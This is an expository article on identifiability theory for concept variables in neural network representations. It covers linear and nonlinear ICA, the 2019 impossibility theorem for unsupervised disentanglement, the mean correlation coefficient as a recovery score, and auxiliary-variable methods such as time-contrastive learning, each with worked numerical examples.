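# Identifiability of Concept Variables in Learned Representations

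## What it means to identify a concept in a representation

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into vectors of numbers, called representations, that its later layers use to compute an output. Researchers often look for a coordinate, or a direction in the space of vectors, that tracks a human concept such as the size of an object, the tense of a verb or the sentiment of a review. Identifiability theory, a part of statistics, studies whether such a search has a unique answer. A statistical model is identifiable when different settings of its unknown parts always produce different data, so that enough data would determine those parts. If two settings produce exactly the same data, collecting more data cannot show which is correct.

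Suppose two networks fit the same data equally well, but one encodes sentiment in a single coordinate and the other spreads it over fifty. We can edit "the sentiment coordinate" in the first network, but the second has no such coordinate, and the data give no reason to prefer either network.

### The model and the definition

In the standard setup, a vector of latent variables z = (z₁, …, z_d) takes a random value, and a mixing function g turns that value into the observed data, x = g(z). For example, if the data are pictures of a disc on a black background, the latent variables could be the disc's horizontal position z₁, its vertical position z₂ and its brightness z₃, and g is the procedure that draws the pixels. An observer sees only the pixels. A trained encoder f computes a representation ẑ = f(x), which is meant to match z. A latent variable that should correspond to a concept people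 use is called a concept variable. Most theory assumes that g is injective, meaning that two different values of z never give the same x, because otherwise no encoder could recover z.

The combined map h = f∘g takes the true latent variables to the learned ones, so it shows how well the encoder recovers them. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) uses this map to define recovery. The encoder identifies the latent variables "up to" a class of transformations if h belongs to that class. For example, if the class contains only reorderings and rescalings, ẑ has the same entries as the true z, but possibly in a different order and on different scales.

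That describes one encoder. Identifiability concerns a whole class of models. Let θ stand for everything unknown, that is, the distribution of z together with the mixing function, and let p_θ(x) be the data distribution that results. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, write the ideal as an implication:

p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for all x  ⇒  θ = θ′

In the strict sense, identifiability requires that any two parameter settings θ and θ′ that produce the same data distribution be equal. This is usually too much to ask, since nothing in the pixels determines whether brightness is variable 1 or variable 3. Most results therefore require only θ ~ θ′, where ~ is an equivalence relation such as "the same after reordering the latent variables". Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that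 the definition then involves the particular model, the class of alternative models that could have produced the data, and the relation ~. The statement "this representation is identifiable" does not specify the class or the relation.

The left-hand side of the implication requires a perfect fit and compares complete distributions, which an observer could know only from infinite data. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, therefore call identifiability an asymptotic property that finite data cannot achieve. A positive result means only that no competing model in the class fits equally well. Training may still stop at a bad solution, and the process that produced the data may lie outside the class. Overcoming a negative result requires a new assumption or a new kind of data, because more data of the same kind and better optimisation do not help.

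### From arbitrary mixing to one concept per coordinate

The remaining ambiguity is the set of transformations of z that the data and the assumptions cannot rule out. Four kinds are common, and the disc illustrates each one below.

| Remaining ambiguity | What the encoder may have learned | What a reader may claim about one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Any invertible function of (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Nothing: it may depend on all three variables in any way |
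| Linear | An invertible matrix times z, plus a constant | It is a weighted sum of the three variables, with unknown weights |
| Block | Two coordinates that depend only on position (z₁, z₂), and one that depends only on brightness z₃ | It concerns position alone, or brightness alone |
| Componentwise | The three variables in some order, each transformed separately | It carries exactly one variable, on an unknown scale |

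Linear identifiability is more useful than it appears from the third column. Raising the brightness by a fixed amount shifts ẑ by the same vector in every picture, so brightness has a direction in the representation even if no single coordinate corresponds to it. Anyone with enough labelled pictures can use linear regression to find the weights that recover brightness from ẑ. However, linear identifiability gives no reason to look at coordinate 7 by itself.

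The table orders the kinds of identifiability by what a reader may claim about a coordinate, but they are not strictly nested. Linear identifiability excludes the curved mixing of the two positions that block identifiability allows within their block, but it lets brightness leak into every coordinate, which block identifiability does not. Componentwise identifiability also has grades. If each variable may go through its own continuous invertible function, the brightness coordinate always rises or always falls as brightness increases, but equal steps in the coordinate need not be equal steps in brightness. If only reordering and rescaling remain, equal steps in the coordinate do correspond to equal steps in brightness. Xi and Bloem-Reddy reserve "strong identifiability" for the case where no ambiguity remains. Under all of these grades, someone still has to inspect a coordinate to recognize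 that it represents brightness.

How much ambiguity is tolerable depends on how the representation is used. Xi and Bloem-Reddy treat a downstream task as a function of the model and the inferred latent variables, and show that a weakly identifiable model is good enough when the task gives the same output for all the models that cannot be distinguished using the data. If the only ambiguity is a rotation, turning up one coordinate to make the disc brighter is not safe, but searching for a picture's nearest neighbours is, because rotations preserve distances.

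### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties, both called identifiability, in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. Let f and f′ be the encoders from any two trainings that both reach the lowest possible expected loss. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a group of transformations if f = h∘f′ for some h in the group. It is structurally identifiable if h∘f = u for some h in the group, where u(x) is the latent value that actually generated x. They call statistically identifiable representations "consistent" and structurally identifiable ones "consistently 'correct'". Both definitions have approximate versions, in which the two sides of the equation may differ by up to a tolerance ε.

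Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If h∘f = u and h′∘f′ = u, then f = h⁻¹∘h′∘f′, so the two runs agree up to a transformation in the group. The converse is false, as the next example shows.

Statistical and structural identifiability require different evidence. Researchers can test statistical identifiability by training a network twice and comparing the results. A direct test of structural identifiability needs the true latent variables, which in practice means using simulated data or images rendered from known settings. It also requires a philosophical commitment, as Xi and Bloem-Reddy note, that the latent variables are objectively real and that the model class contains the process that generated the data. These assumptions are easy to accept for a disc on a screen but less obvious for "sentiment".

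### A worked example: two variables and a rotation

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1), and let the mixing be linear:

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂
x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂

Both observations have variance 5, and their covariance is 4. Since x is Gaussian with mean zero, these numbers determine its distribution.

Now rotate the latent variables by about 37 degrees, an angle whose cosine is 0.8 and whose sine is 0.6:

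z₁′ = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂
z₂′ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

Each new variable has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So z₁′ and z₂′ are also two independent standard Gaussians. Written in terms of them, the same data are

x₁ = z₁′ + 2z₂′
x₂ = −0.4z₁′ + 2.2z₂′

The variances are again both 5 and the covariance is 4. Under the original model, the observation x = (2, 1) comes from z = (1, 0), so concept one is present and concept two is absent. Under the rotated model, it comes from z′ = (0.8, 0.6), so both are present. Both models fit any dataset equally well, and the same is true for a rotation by any other angle. Khemakhem and colleagues use this rotation to show why an ordinary variational autoencoder is not identifiable. Such a network learns a decoder and uses a simple fixed distribution over latent variables,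 and the decoder can undo any rotation as its first operation.

Replace the Gaussians with fair coins, so that z₁ and z₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The means, variances and covariances don't change. The 37-degree rotation sends the four equally likely outcomes to new places:

| (z₁, z₂) | (z₁′, z₂′) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| (1, −1) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1.4, 0.2) |
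| (−1, −1) | (−0.2, −1.4) |

The rotated variables are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. For example, if z₁′ = 0.2, then z₂′ must be 1.4. A model that assumes independent latent variables therefore rules out this rotation.

The coin example generalizes. This follows from Darmois's theorem: if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. In the rotation above, z₁ and z₂ both appear in both sums, so the sums can be independent only if z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian. If the original variables are not Gaussian, the new ones can be independent only if each original variable appears in just one of them, which leaves reordering and rescaling. The same holds if one of the original variables is Gaussian, because any rotation that mixes variables mixes at least two, and both would have to be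 Gaussian.

This is the result behind linear independent component analysis (ICA), which Squires and Ravikumar adapt from work that Pierre Comon published in 1994. If the latent variables are independent, at most one is Gaussian and the mixing is linear and injective, then the data determine the latent variables up to order and scale. Fixing every variance at 1 removes the freedom of scale but not of sign. (Squires and Ravikumar state their version as relabelling alone. Flipping the sign of a variable preserves independence and variance too, so sign flips belong in the remaining ambiguity.)

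ICA algorithms follow the same logic. They first whiten the data by applying a linear map that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. This uses all the information in the covariance and leaves an unknown rotation, possibly with a reflection. The algorithms then search for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent, or as far from Gaussian, as possible.

Principal component analysis (PCA) achieves statistical but not structural identifiability on the data above. It finds the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, which here are always x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, up to scale and sign. In terms of the latent variables, these are 3z₁ + 3z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Every run therefore gives the same answer, but each coordinate mixes the two concepts in equal parts.

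Nelson and colleagues tried ICA on the representations of trained networks, where nobody knows whether its assumptions hold. They took pairs of models trained independently with the same architecture, loss and data, and aligned the two representations as well as a given type of alignment allowed. They measured the error as the remaining distance between the representations, divided by the diameter of the representation space. For two small Pythia language models, the error was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates and 0.150 after the best rigid alignment (rotations and reflections). Both alignments used matched examples from the two models. ICA, which needs none, left an error of 0.202, closing about a quarter of the gap between reordering and rigid alignment. It closed 59% of that gap for a pair of masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image.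 ICA therefore removes some of the leftover rotation in real networks but leaves much of it.

### The ambiguity as an intersection

In the example, two separate assumptions did the work. One was about the distribution of the concepts (independent, then also non-Gaussian), and the other was about the mixing (linear). Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem turns this into a general recipe. It uses two sets of transformations of the latent variables:

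- The *distribution set* contains every transformation that carries one permitted concept distribution to another permitted one.
- The *mixing set* contains every transformation that connects two permitted mixing functions, so that applying the transformation and then one function gives the other function.

Under the theorem, any remaining ambiguity comes from transformations that belong to both sets. If all of these belong to a group of harmless transformations, such as reorderings, then the model is identifiable up to that group.

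Suppose there is no noise, and a model with concept distribution P and mixing function g gives the same data distribution as a model with P′ and g′. Define τ = g′⁻¹∘g, which sends a latent value forward through g and back through g′. Then g = g′∘τ, so τ is in the mixing set. Because x has the same distribution under both models, pulling that distribution back through g′ gives P′. So τ carries P to P′ and is also in the distribution set. Any two models that fit equally well therefore differ by a transformation in both sets.

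For linear mixing, the mixing set consists of all invertible linear maps. If the concept distributions are independent with variance 1 and may be Gaussian, the linear maps that pass the distribution test are exactly the rotations and reflections, including the 37-degree rotation. Excluding Gaussians rules out every rotation that mixes variables. Allowing nonlinear mixing enlarges the mixing set so much that independence no longer helps, which is the impossibility result for nonlinear mixing. The recipe also explains a difference that Xi and Bloem-Reddy discuss between ICA and factor analysis, an older method with the same linear form. Factor analysis can determine scale but not rotation, while the reverse is true of ICA. This is because factor analysis fixes the concept distribution as a standard Gaussian, which rotations preserve but rescalings change. ICA leaves the distribution open, so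 a rescaled variable is as acceptable as the original.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy had already proved an intersection theorem for models that one can analyse as if they were noiseless. Squires and Ravikumar extend it to a wider range of noisy mixing, under a condition. In plain words, every permitted model must first apply an injective map to the concepts and then pass the result through one shared noise process, the same for all models. That noise process must never merge two distributions: if the noiseless values have different distributions, the noisy values must too. Gaussian noise with a known covariance, added after mixing, qualifies. (The full theorem also requires the injective maps to be continuous, and the permitted concept distributions to cover the whole concept space and agree on which events have probability zero.)

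An example adapted from their paper shows what goes wrong without a shared noise process. A sensor reads "u" half the time and "v" half the time. In one model, concepts a and b are equally common, a always gives u, and b always gives v. In another, a occurs three quarters of the time but gives u in only two thirds of those cases, while b always gives v. Since ¾ × ⅔ = ½, both models give the same distribution of readings. All the randomness comes from the concepts in the first model, but some comes from the measurement in the second, and the readings are not enough to tell which model is right. Requiring a shared noise process excludes such pairs.

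Other approaches in the field differ in which set they shrink. Some use class labels, time segments, pairs of related observations or interventions to constrain the concept distributions, so fewer transformations pass the distribution test. Other approaches shrink the mixing set by restricting how the latent variables produce the data.

### Scoring recovery: the mean correlation coefficient

To check a theorem by experiment, researchers generate data from known latent variables z, train an encoder and compare its output ẑ with z. The most common score for this comparison is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 conference and journal papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, and found that 25 used MCC. Nine used R², the next most common score.

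The difficulty is that a good encoder may return the variables in any order. Suppose an experiment with three latent variables gives these correlations:

| | ẑ₁ | ẑ₂ | ẑ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.70 | −0.65 | 0.10 |
| z₂ | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| z₃ | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.95 |

The calculation begins by dropping the minus signs, because the sign of a learned coordinate is arbitrary. It then pairs each true variable with a different learned coordinate so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible. Taking the biggest entries first would pair z₃ with ẑ₃ and z₁ with ẑ₁, which forces z₂ onto ẑ₂ and gives 0.95 + 0.70 + 0.10 = 1.75. Pairing z₁ with ẑ₂ and z₂ with ẑ₁ is better: 0.65 + 0.68 + 0.95 = 2.28. The MCC is the average over the best pairing, here 2.28 / 3 = 0.76. In symbols, with C(i, j) for the absolute correlation between zᵢ and ẑⱼ,

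MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σᵢ C(i, π(i))

where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) uses the score in this form to test recovery up to order and scale. With many variables there are too many pairings to try one by one, and a standard assignment method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one.

A score of 1 means that each learned coordinate is a rescaled copy of one true variable. The encoder that rotates two independent variables by 37 degrees has an MCC of 0.8, because each true variable has a correlation of 0.8 with the learned coordinate matched to it. A 45-degree rotation mixes the two variables equally and still scores 0.71, the minimum for any rotation of two such variables. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the encoder has separated the concepts 80% of the way. The score can also be misleading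 when the true variables correlate with one another or when there are few samples.

To measure linear identifiability, a weaker guarantee, researchers fit a linear regression from ẑ to z and report R², the share of the variance in z that the regression explains. Both rotated encoders have an R² of 1. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) uses the MCC for a block of variables that the encoder should recover one by one, and R² for a block that it need only recover as a whole. Some work on language models keeps the name MCC but drops the one-to-one pairing. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) pairs each concept with the learned feature that correlates with it most, so two concepts may share a feature, and the scores are not comparable with those from one-to-one pairing.

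## Unlabelled images with independent factors

Linear ICA depends on linear mixing, but images are not linear mixtures of their concepts. For example, moving a disc across a screen turns some pixels off and others on. When the mixing function can be any invertible function, independence is not enough to identify the concepts from single images with no labels, time order or pairs.

The two fair coins from the linear case, each +1 or −1, already show the problem. Define

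ẑ₁ = z₁
ẑ₂ = z₁z₂

The new ẑ₂ records whether the two coins agree. Whatever z₁ is, they agree half the time, so ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are again two independent fair coins. A nonlinear decoder can recover the original second coin as ẑ₁ẑ₂ and then produce exactly the same data. This alternative does not arise in linear ICA, because no linear map computes a product. With nonlinear mixing, the data are not enough to determine whether the second concept is "coin two shows heads" or "the coins agree".

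### Independent components are too easy to find

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the general argument to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Take two dependent measurements, such as the height and weight of adults. Keep height, and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of height. In symbols, with F₁ for the cumulative distribution function of x₁ (the probability of a value at or below a given one),

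ẑ₁ = F₁(x₁)
ẑ₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

With more measurements, we replace each one with its percentile given all the earlier ones. This gives independent uniform variables for any continuous data.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) point out in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* that this has an absurd consequence: the first observed variable always counts as one of the independent components. For images, whichever pixel is listed first would be a concept.

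Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and explained how to construct families of them. These solutions differ by much more than order and scale. They also showed that, in two dimensions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles and some further assumptions hold.

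### The theorem of 2019

Twenty years later, many deep-learning researchers were trying to learn disentangled representations from images alone. In a disentangled representation, changing one underlying factor changes one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved an impossibility theorem about this goal in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

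Let z have at least two coordinates and a density that factorises, p(z) = p(z₁)⋯p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point u.

Under the second property, every new variable responds to every old one. Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) "completely entangled".

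Suppose the true model generates images as x = g(z). A rival model can use the latent variables ẑ = f(z) and the decoder g∘f⁻¹, which undoes f and then applies g. It produces the same images, so the two models have the same data distribution. If each coordinate of an encoder matches one variable in z, then each coordinate mixes all the variables in ẑ. Any method that uses only x must therefore fail for at least one of the two models. In Squires and Ravikumar's recipe, f passes the distribution test, and because the mixing is arbitrary, it also passes the mixing test.

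*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2020) contrasts this failure, which more data cannot fix, with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of labelled examples grows.

The proof constructs f explicitly. In it, F applies each latent variable's cumulative distribution function to that variable, and Φ applies the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function to each coordinate.

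1. Apply F. Each coordinate becomes uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹. Each coordinate becomes a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The coordinates are still independent standard Gaussians.
4. Apply Φ and then F⁻¹, which restores the original distribution.

As one formula,

f(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(A Φ⁻¹(F(z))))

Only step 3 mixes coordinates. The other steps apply an increasing function to each coordinate separately, so where the densities are positive, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ has the same sign as the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ and is never zero, because A has no zero entries. To get infinitely many such matrices, the proof uses reflections A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector. The diagonal entries are 1 − 2vᵢ² and the others are −2vᵢvⱼ, so any v with no entry equal to 0 or ±√½ works.

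### The construction on two uniform variables

Let z₁ be the horizontal position of a disc and z₂ its brightness, independent and each uniform between 0 and 1. Let A be the 45-degree rotation that sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). Since the variables are already uniform, F leaves them unchanged.

| (z₁, z₂) | As Gaussians | After the rotation | (ẑ₁, ẑ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
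| (0.50, 0.84) | (0, 0.99) | (−0.70, 0.70) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (0.99, 0.99) | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

Only the brightness changes between the first and second rows, and only the position changes between the second and third, but both new coordinates change each time. Yet over many pictures ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are independent and uniform, just like z₁ and z₂.

Rotating the uniform square directly by 45 degrees would make its coordinates depend on each other, because the square would become a diamond, and a point at the far left of a diamond must be halfway up. Mapping the variables to Gaussians before rotating avoids this, because a cloud of independent standard Gaussians is round and looks the same after any rotation. That mapping is nonlinear, so linear mixing rules it out, which is why independent non-Gaussian variables can be identified in linear ICA but not here.

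*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) treats this map and Darmois's construction as the two standard counterexamples for nonlinear ICA. It also notes that Darmois's construction produces independent components even when the true latent variables depend on one another. The 2019 paper proves its theorem only for independent factors but predicts that the result extends further. Gresele and colleagues conclude that no fixed distribution over the latent variables, independent or otherwise, is enough by itself to guarantee identifiability.

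### What the variational autoencoders optimise

In 2019 the leading methods for this task were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each image x, a VAE's encoder outputs a distribution q(z|x) over codes, and its decoder p(x|z) tries to rebuild the image from a code sampled from that distribution. Training maximises the average over images of

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It penalises codes that stray from a fixed distribution p(z), usually independent standard Gaussians. The six methods that Locatello and colleagues tested modify this objective:

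| Method | Change to the objective |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | Multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually above 1 |
| AnnealedVAE | Holds the KL term near a target that rises during training, so that the network can take on one factor at a time |
| FactorVAE and β-TCVAE | Penalise the total correlation of the codes, which is zero only if the coordinates are independent; the two methods estimate it differently |
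| DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II | Push the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity, using the encoder's mean codes (I) or sampled codes (II) |

All six encourage the coordinates to be independent across the pooled codes from all images. But suppose a network has found the true factors, with a total correlation of zero. If we apply f to its codes and the decoder first undoes f, the reconstructions, total correlation and covariance matrix all stay the same. A penalty that depends only on the pooled distribution of codes therefore cannot favour the true factors over the entangled ones. With a standard Gaussian p(z), F and Φ cancel in the formula for f, which leaves the same kind of rotation that makes an ordinary VAE unidentifiable. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the VAE as a nonlinear PCA. It may find the low-dimensional surface on which the data lie, but individual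 coordinates on that surface need not mean anything.

The training objective can still prefer some rotations to others. Training computes the KL term image by image, and these encoders give each coordinate its own variance but cannot represent correlations between the coordinates of one image's code. After a rotation, the uncertainty around a code may be correlated, and then the encoder cannot reproduce the rotated solution exactly. The resulting preference comes from the form of the encoder and is not guaranteed to favour the true factors. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) gives a related explanation of why VAEs often do well on synthetic images: they tend to learn decoders in which different latent variables change the picture in perpendicular directions.

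### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then measured how well the six methods worked. They trained each method on seven data sets, at six regularisation strengths (the weight or target that controls the extra pressure on the codes) and with 50 random seeds. All 12,600 resulting networks had the same architecture, optimiser and number of latent coordinates, which was ten. The factors behind every image were known but not shown to the networks. One data set, dSprites, contains simple shapes that vary in properties such as position and size. Three others are variants of dSprites with random colours, background noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape.

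They scored each network on six published metrics of disentanglement. The mutual information gap, for example, is the difference in the amount of information about a given factor between the two coordinates that carry the most. The gap is large when one coordinate holds the factor alone, and zero when two coordinates share it equally, as after a 45-degree rotation. All the metrics except Modularity broadly agreed with one another.

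Averaged over metrics and data sets, the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in scores, and objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%. Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. Models with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than models with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The share explained by the objective varied widely between data sets. On one metric, it was 1% for a set of car images and 89% for the *Scream* variant.

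Without labels, there was no reliable way to identify the best network, so a researcher could not overcome the large variation between seeds by training fifty networks and keeping the best. Reconstruction error, total correlation and the training objective had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. The team also tried choosing the method and regularisation strength that scored best on one labelled data set and reusing them elsewhere with a new seed. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which this did at least as well as picking a model at random.

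| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A useless rule would score about 50%. The 54.9% applies to someone with a new, unlabelled data set and no agreed metric. The 80.7% requires labels for the data set of interest, and anyone who has those labels could use them for training.

The methods made the sampled codes less correlated, as intended. But researchers usually take the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and for β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger regularisation made the means *more* correlated. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means directly, avoided this. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help a classifier learn from few labels, measured as its accuracy with 100 examples divided by its accuracy with 10,000. Locatello and colleagues caution that this result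 might differ for models that separate the factors properly.

These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it, because the theorem concerns perfect fits and every possible decoder, while the experiment used six objectives and one convolutional architecture. The factors in the images were also discrete, whereas the theorem assumes a density, although the coin example shows that discrete factors have a similar problem. Locatello and colleagues list further limits, including the heavy reliance on synthetic images with a few uniformly distributed factors. However, those factors were independent, as the methods assume, so a violation of that assumption is unlikely to explain the poor results. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), brought the total to over 14,000 models, added a data set of real images of a robotic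 arm, and reached the same conclusions about learning without labels.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that every generative model with independent factors has an entangled alternative among all possible generative models. The proof does not show that the alternative's decoder, g∘f⁻¹, belongs to a narrower class that a researcher has reason to assume, or that training would find it.

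Locatello and colleagues write that unsupervised disentanglement is not necessarily "an impossible endeavour in practice", because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Their theorem shows that this requires inductive biases on both the model and the data. The model needs a built-in preference for particular solutions, and the data must be such that those solutions are the true ones. A bias in the model alone could give statistical identifiability, with every run agreeing on the same wrong concepts. They recommend stating such biases, and any supervision, openly.

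Later work has mostly accepted the theorem and changed one of its assumptions. Some papers add information, such as labels or groupings. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) groups trajectories by the system that produced them and presents this grouping as its way around the theorem. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* instead restricts the decoder by requiring the perpendicular changes described above, and describes its positive result as a challenge to the impossibility result. The two results are compatible because the theorem doesn't require the rival decoder to meet this restriction.

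A third option is to recover each factor only coarsely. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) keeps the unlabelled data, allows any smooth mixing function with a smooth inverse, and does not assume independent factors. It assumes instead that the density of the latent variables has sudden jumps, at values of each factor that do not depend on the other factors. Suppose that discs just below a certain brightness are much rarer than discs just above it, wherever they are on the screen. Smooth mixing can stretch the density but cannot remove the jump, so the boundary between dim and bright remains in the pixel data. Such boundaries form a grid, and an encoder can align its coordinates with it. The entangling function f is not a counterexample here, because F has a kink wherever the density jumps, which makes f non-smooth. The encoder is guaranteed to recover whether a disc is dim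 or bright, but not exactly how bright it is.

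## Data sorted by time segment or class label

The entangled models in the previous section have to reproduce only one data distribution. If the data are instead sorted into environments, such as time segments or classes, and the latent variables have a different distribution in each, then an entangled model must match the data in every environment with a single decoder. Far fewer models can do this.

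For example, data from one environment with independent standard Gaussian latent variables cannot rule out the 37-degree rotation. Suppose z₁ has variance 4 in a second environment, while z₂ has variance 1. In the second environment, the rotated variables have covariance 0.48 × 4 − 0.48 × 1 = 1.44, so they are not independent. A model that assumes independent latent variables in every environment therefore cannot use this rotation.

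An auxiliary variable u records which environment each example comes from. The mixing function may be nonlinear and unknown, but it must be the same in every environment. The n latent variables must be independent given u, so p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u)⋯p(zₙ | u), and their distributions must change with u. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) calls auxiliary variables the dominant device for extending ICA to nonlinear mixing.

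Variables can be independent given u but dependent overall. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives an example in which two signals both depend on u, and each has its own noise. They are dependent in the pooled data but independent at any fixed value of u. If discs are higher and brighter by day than by night, height and brightness correlate overall but may be independent within each period.

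### Subtracting one environment from another

Without noise, and with as many observed variables as latent ones, the log-density of the data in environment u is

log p(x | u) = Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | u) + log |det J(x)|

where z = g⁻¹(x) and J is the Jacobian of g⁻¹, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The last term accounts for the way g stretches and squeezes space. Nobody knows this term, because nobody knows g, but it is the same in every environment. Subtracting the log-density in one environment from that in another removes it.

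Take two Gaussian latent variables with mean zero and three environments:

| Environment | Variance of z₁ | Variance of z₂ | Log-density minus that in u₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u₁ | ½ | 1 | 0.35 − z₁²/2 |
| u₂ | 1 | ½ | 0.35 − z₂²/2 |

However complicated g is, the relative likelihood of a picture in u₁ versus u₀ depends only on z₁. An observer can estimate the differences in the last column from the data without knowing g. But because the observer doesn't know the variances, they know only that each difference is a weighted sum of z₁² and z₂², plus a constant. They can therefore recover the squares only up to a linear transformation and added constants.

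### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this subtraction into a training method for time series:

1. Cut the series into segments and label every data point with the number of its segment.
2. Train a neural network to predict the segment number from the data point. Its last hidden layer computes a vector h(x), and a linear layer turns h(x) into a score for each segment.
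3. Discard the linear layer and apply linear ICA to h(x).

If the segments are equally long, the best possible classifier has scores that equal differences between log-densities:

wₛ·h(x) + bₛ = log pₛ(x) − log p₁(x)

Here wₛ and bₛ are the weights and bias for segment s. The Jacobian cancels on the right, as before. In the simplest version of the model, this leaves a weighted sum of q(z₁), …, q(zₙ), where q is a fixed function such as the square or the absolute value. If h has n coordinates and the weights vary across segments in n linearly independent ways, then h(x) is an invertible linear transformation of these n quantities, plus a constant. Linear ICA is meant to undo the transformation.

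Squares and absolute values do not give the sign of zᵢ. When q rises or falls steadily with |zᵢ|, the sign can still be recovered in principle, because the surface where zᵢ = 0 divides the data space into two halves. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this may be very hard in practice.

They simulated 20 latent variables in segments of 512 points and mixed them with a neural network. The method recovered the variables' absolute values reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while a linear ICA method, a kernel method and a denoising autoencoder failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened as the mixing network became deeper. They also trained the method on magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. A classifier then used the learned features to predict whether a volunteer in a separate session was receiving sounds, images, touch or no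 stimulation. It was more accurate with these features than with the comparison methods' features. This result does not test recovery, because the true sources of the recordings are unknown.

The third step applies linear ICA to all the segments pooled together, but the model guarantees independence only within each segment. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that the step works if the number of segments grows without limit and their distributions are random in a suitable sense, but that this assumption is unrealistic when there are few segments.

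### From time segments to other labels

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) extended the theory to other auxiliary variables u, such as the previous values of a time series, a class label, or the sound or text that accompanies an image. Predicting u need not be of interest in itself. Interventions can also create environments, and researchers can select environments by concept.

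The method trains a network to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled among the examples. The network's score is a sum of terms, each of which combines u with one learned coordinate hᵢ(x). The theorem guarantees componentwise identifiability without a linear ICA step, and it allows the latent variables to come from a wide range of distributions.

The theorem requires what Hyvärinen and colleagues call the Assumption of Variability. At every point in the latent space, the slopes and curvatures of the n variables' log-densities form a vector of 2n numbers. There must be 2n + 1 values of u for which the changes in this vector, relative to the first value, are linearly independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues concede that this is the theorem's only assumption that is not weak or natural. It always fails in the simplest case of time-contrastive learning, where only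 one property of each variable changes, such as its variance. For that case they prove a separate theorem, which leaves a linear ambiguity.

Some choices of u also break conditional independence. If we sort pictures of discs by their total amount of light, then within each group, larger discs must be dimmer, so size and brightness are dependent given u. More generally, Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against computing u from x.

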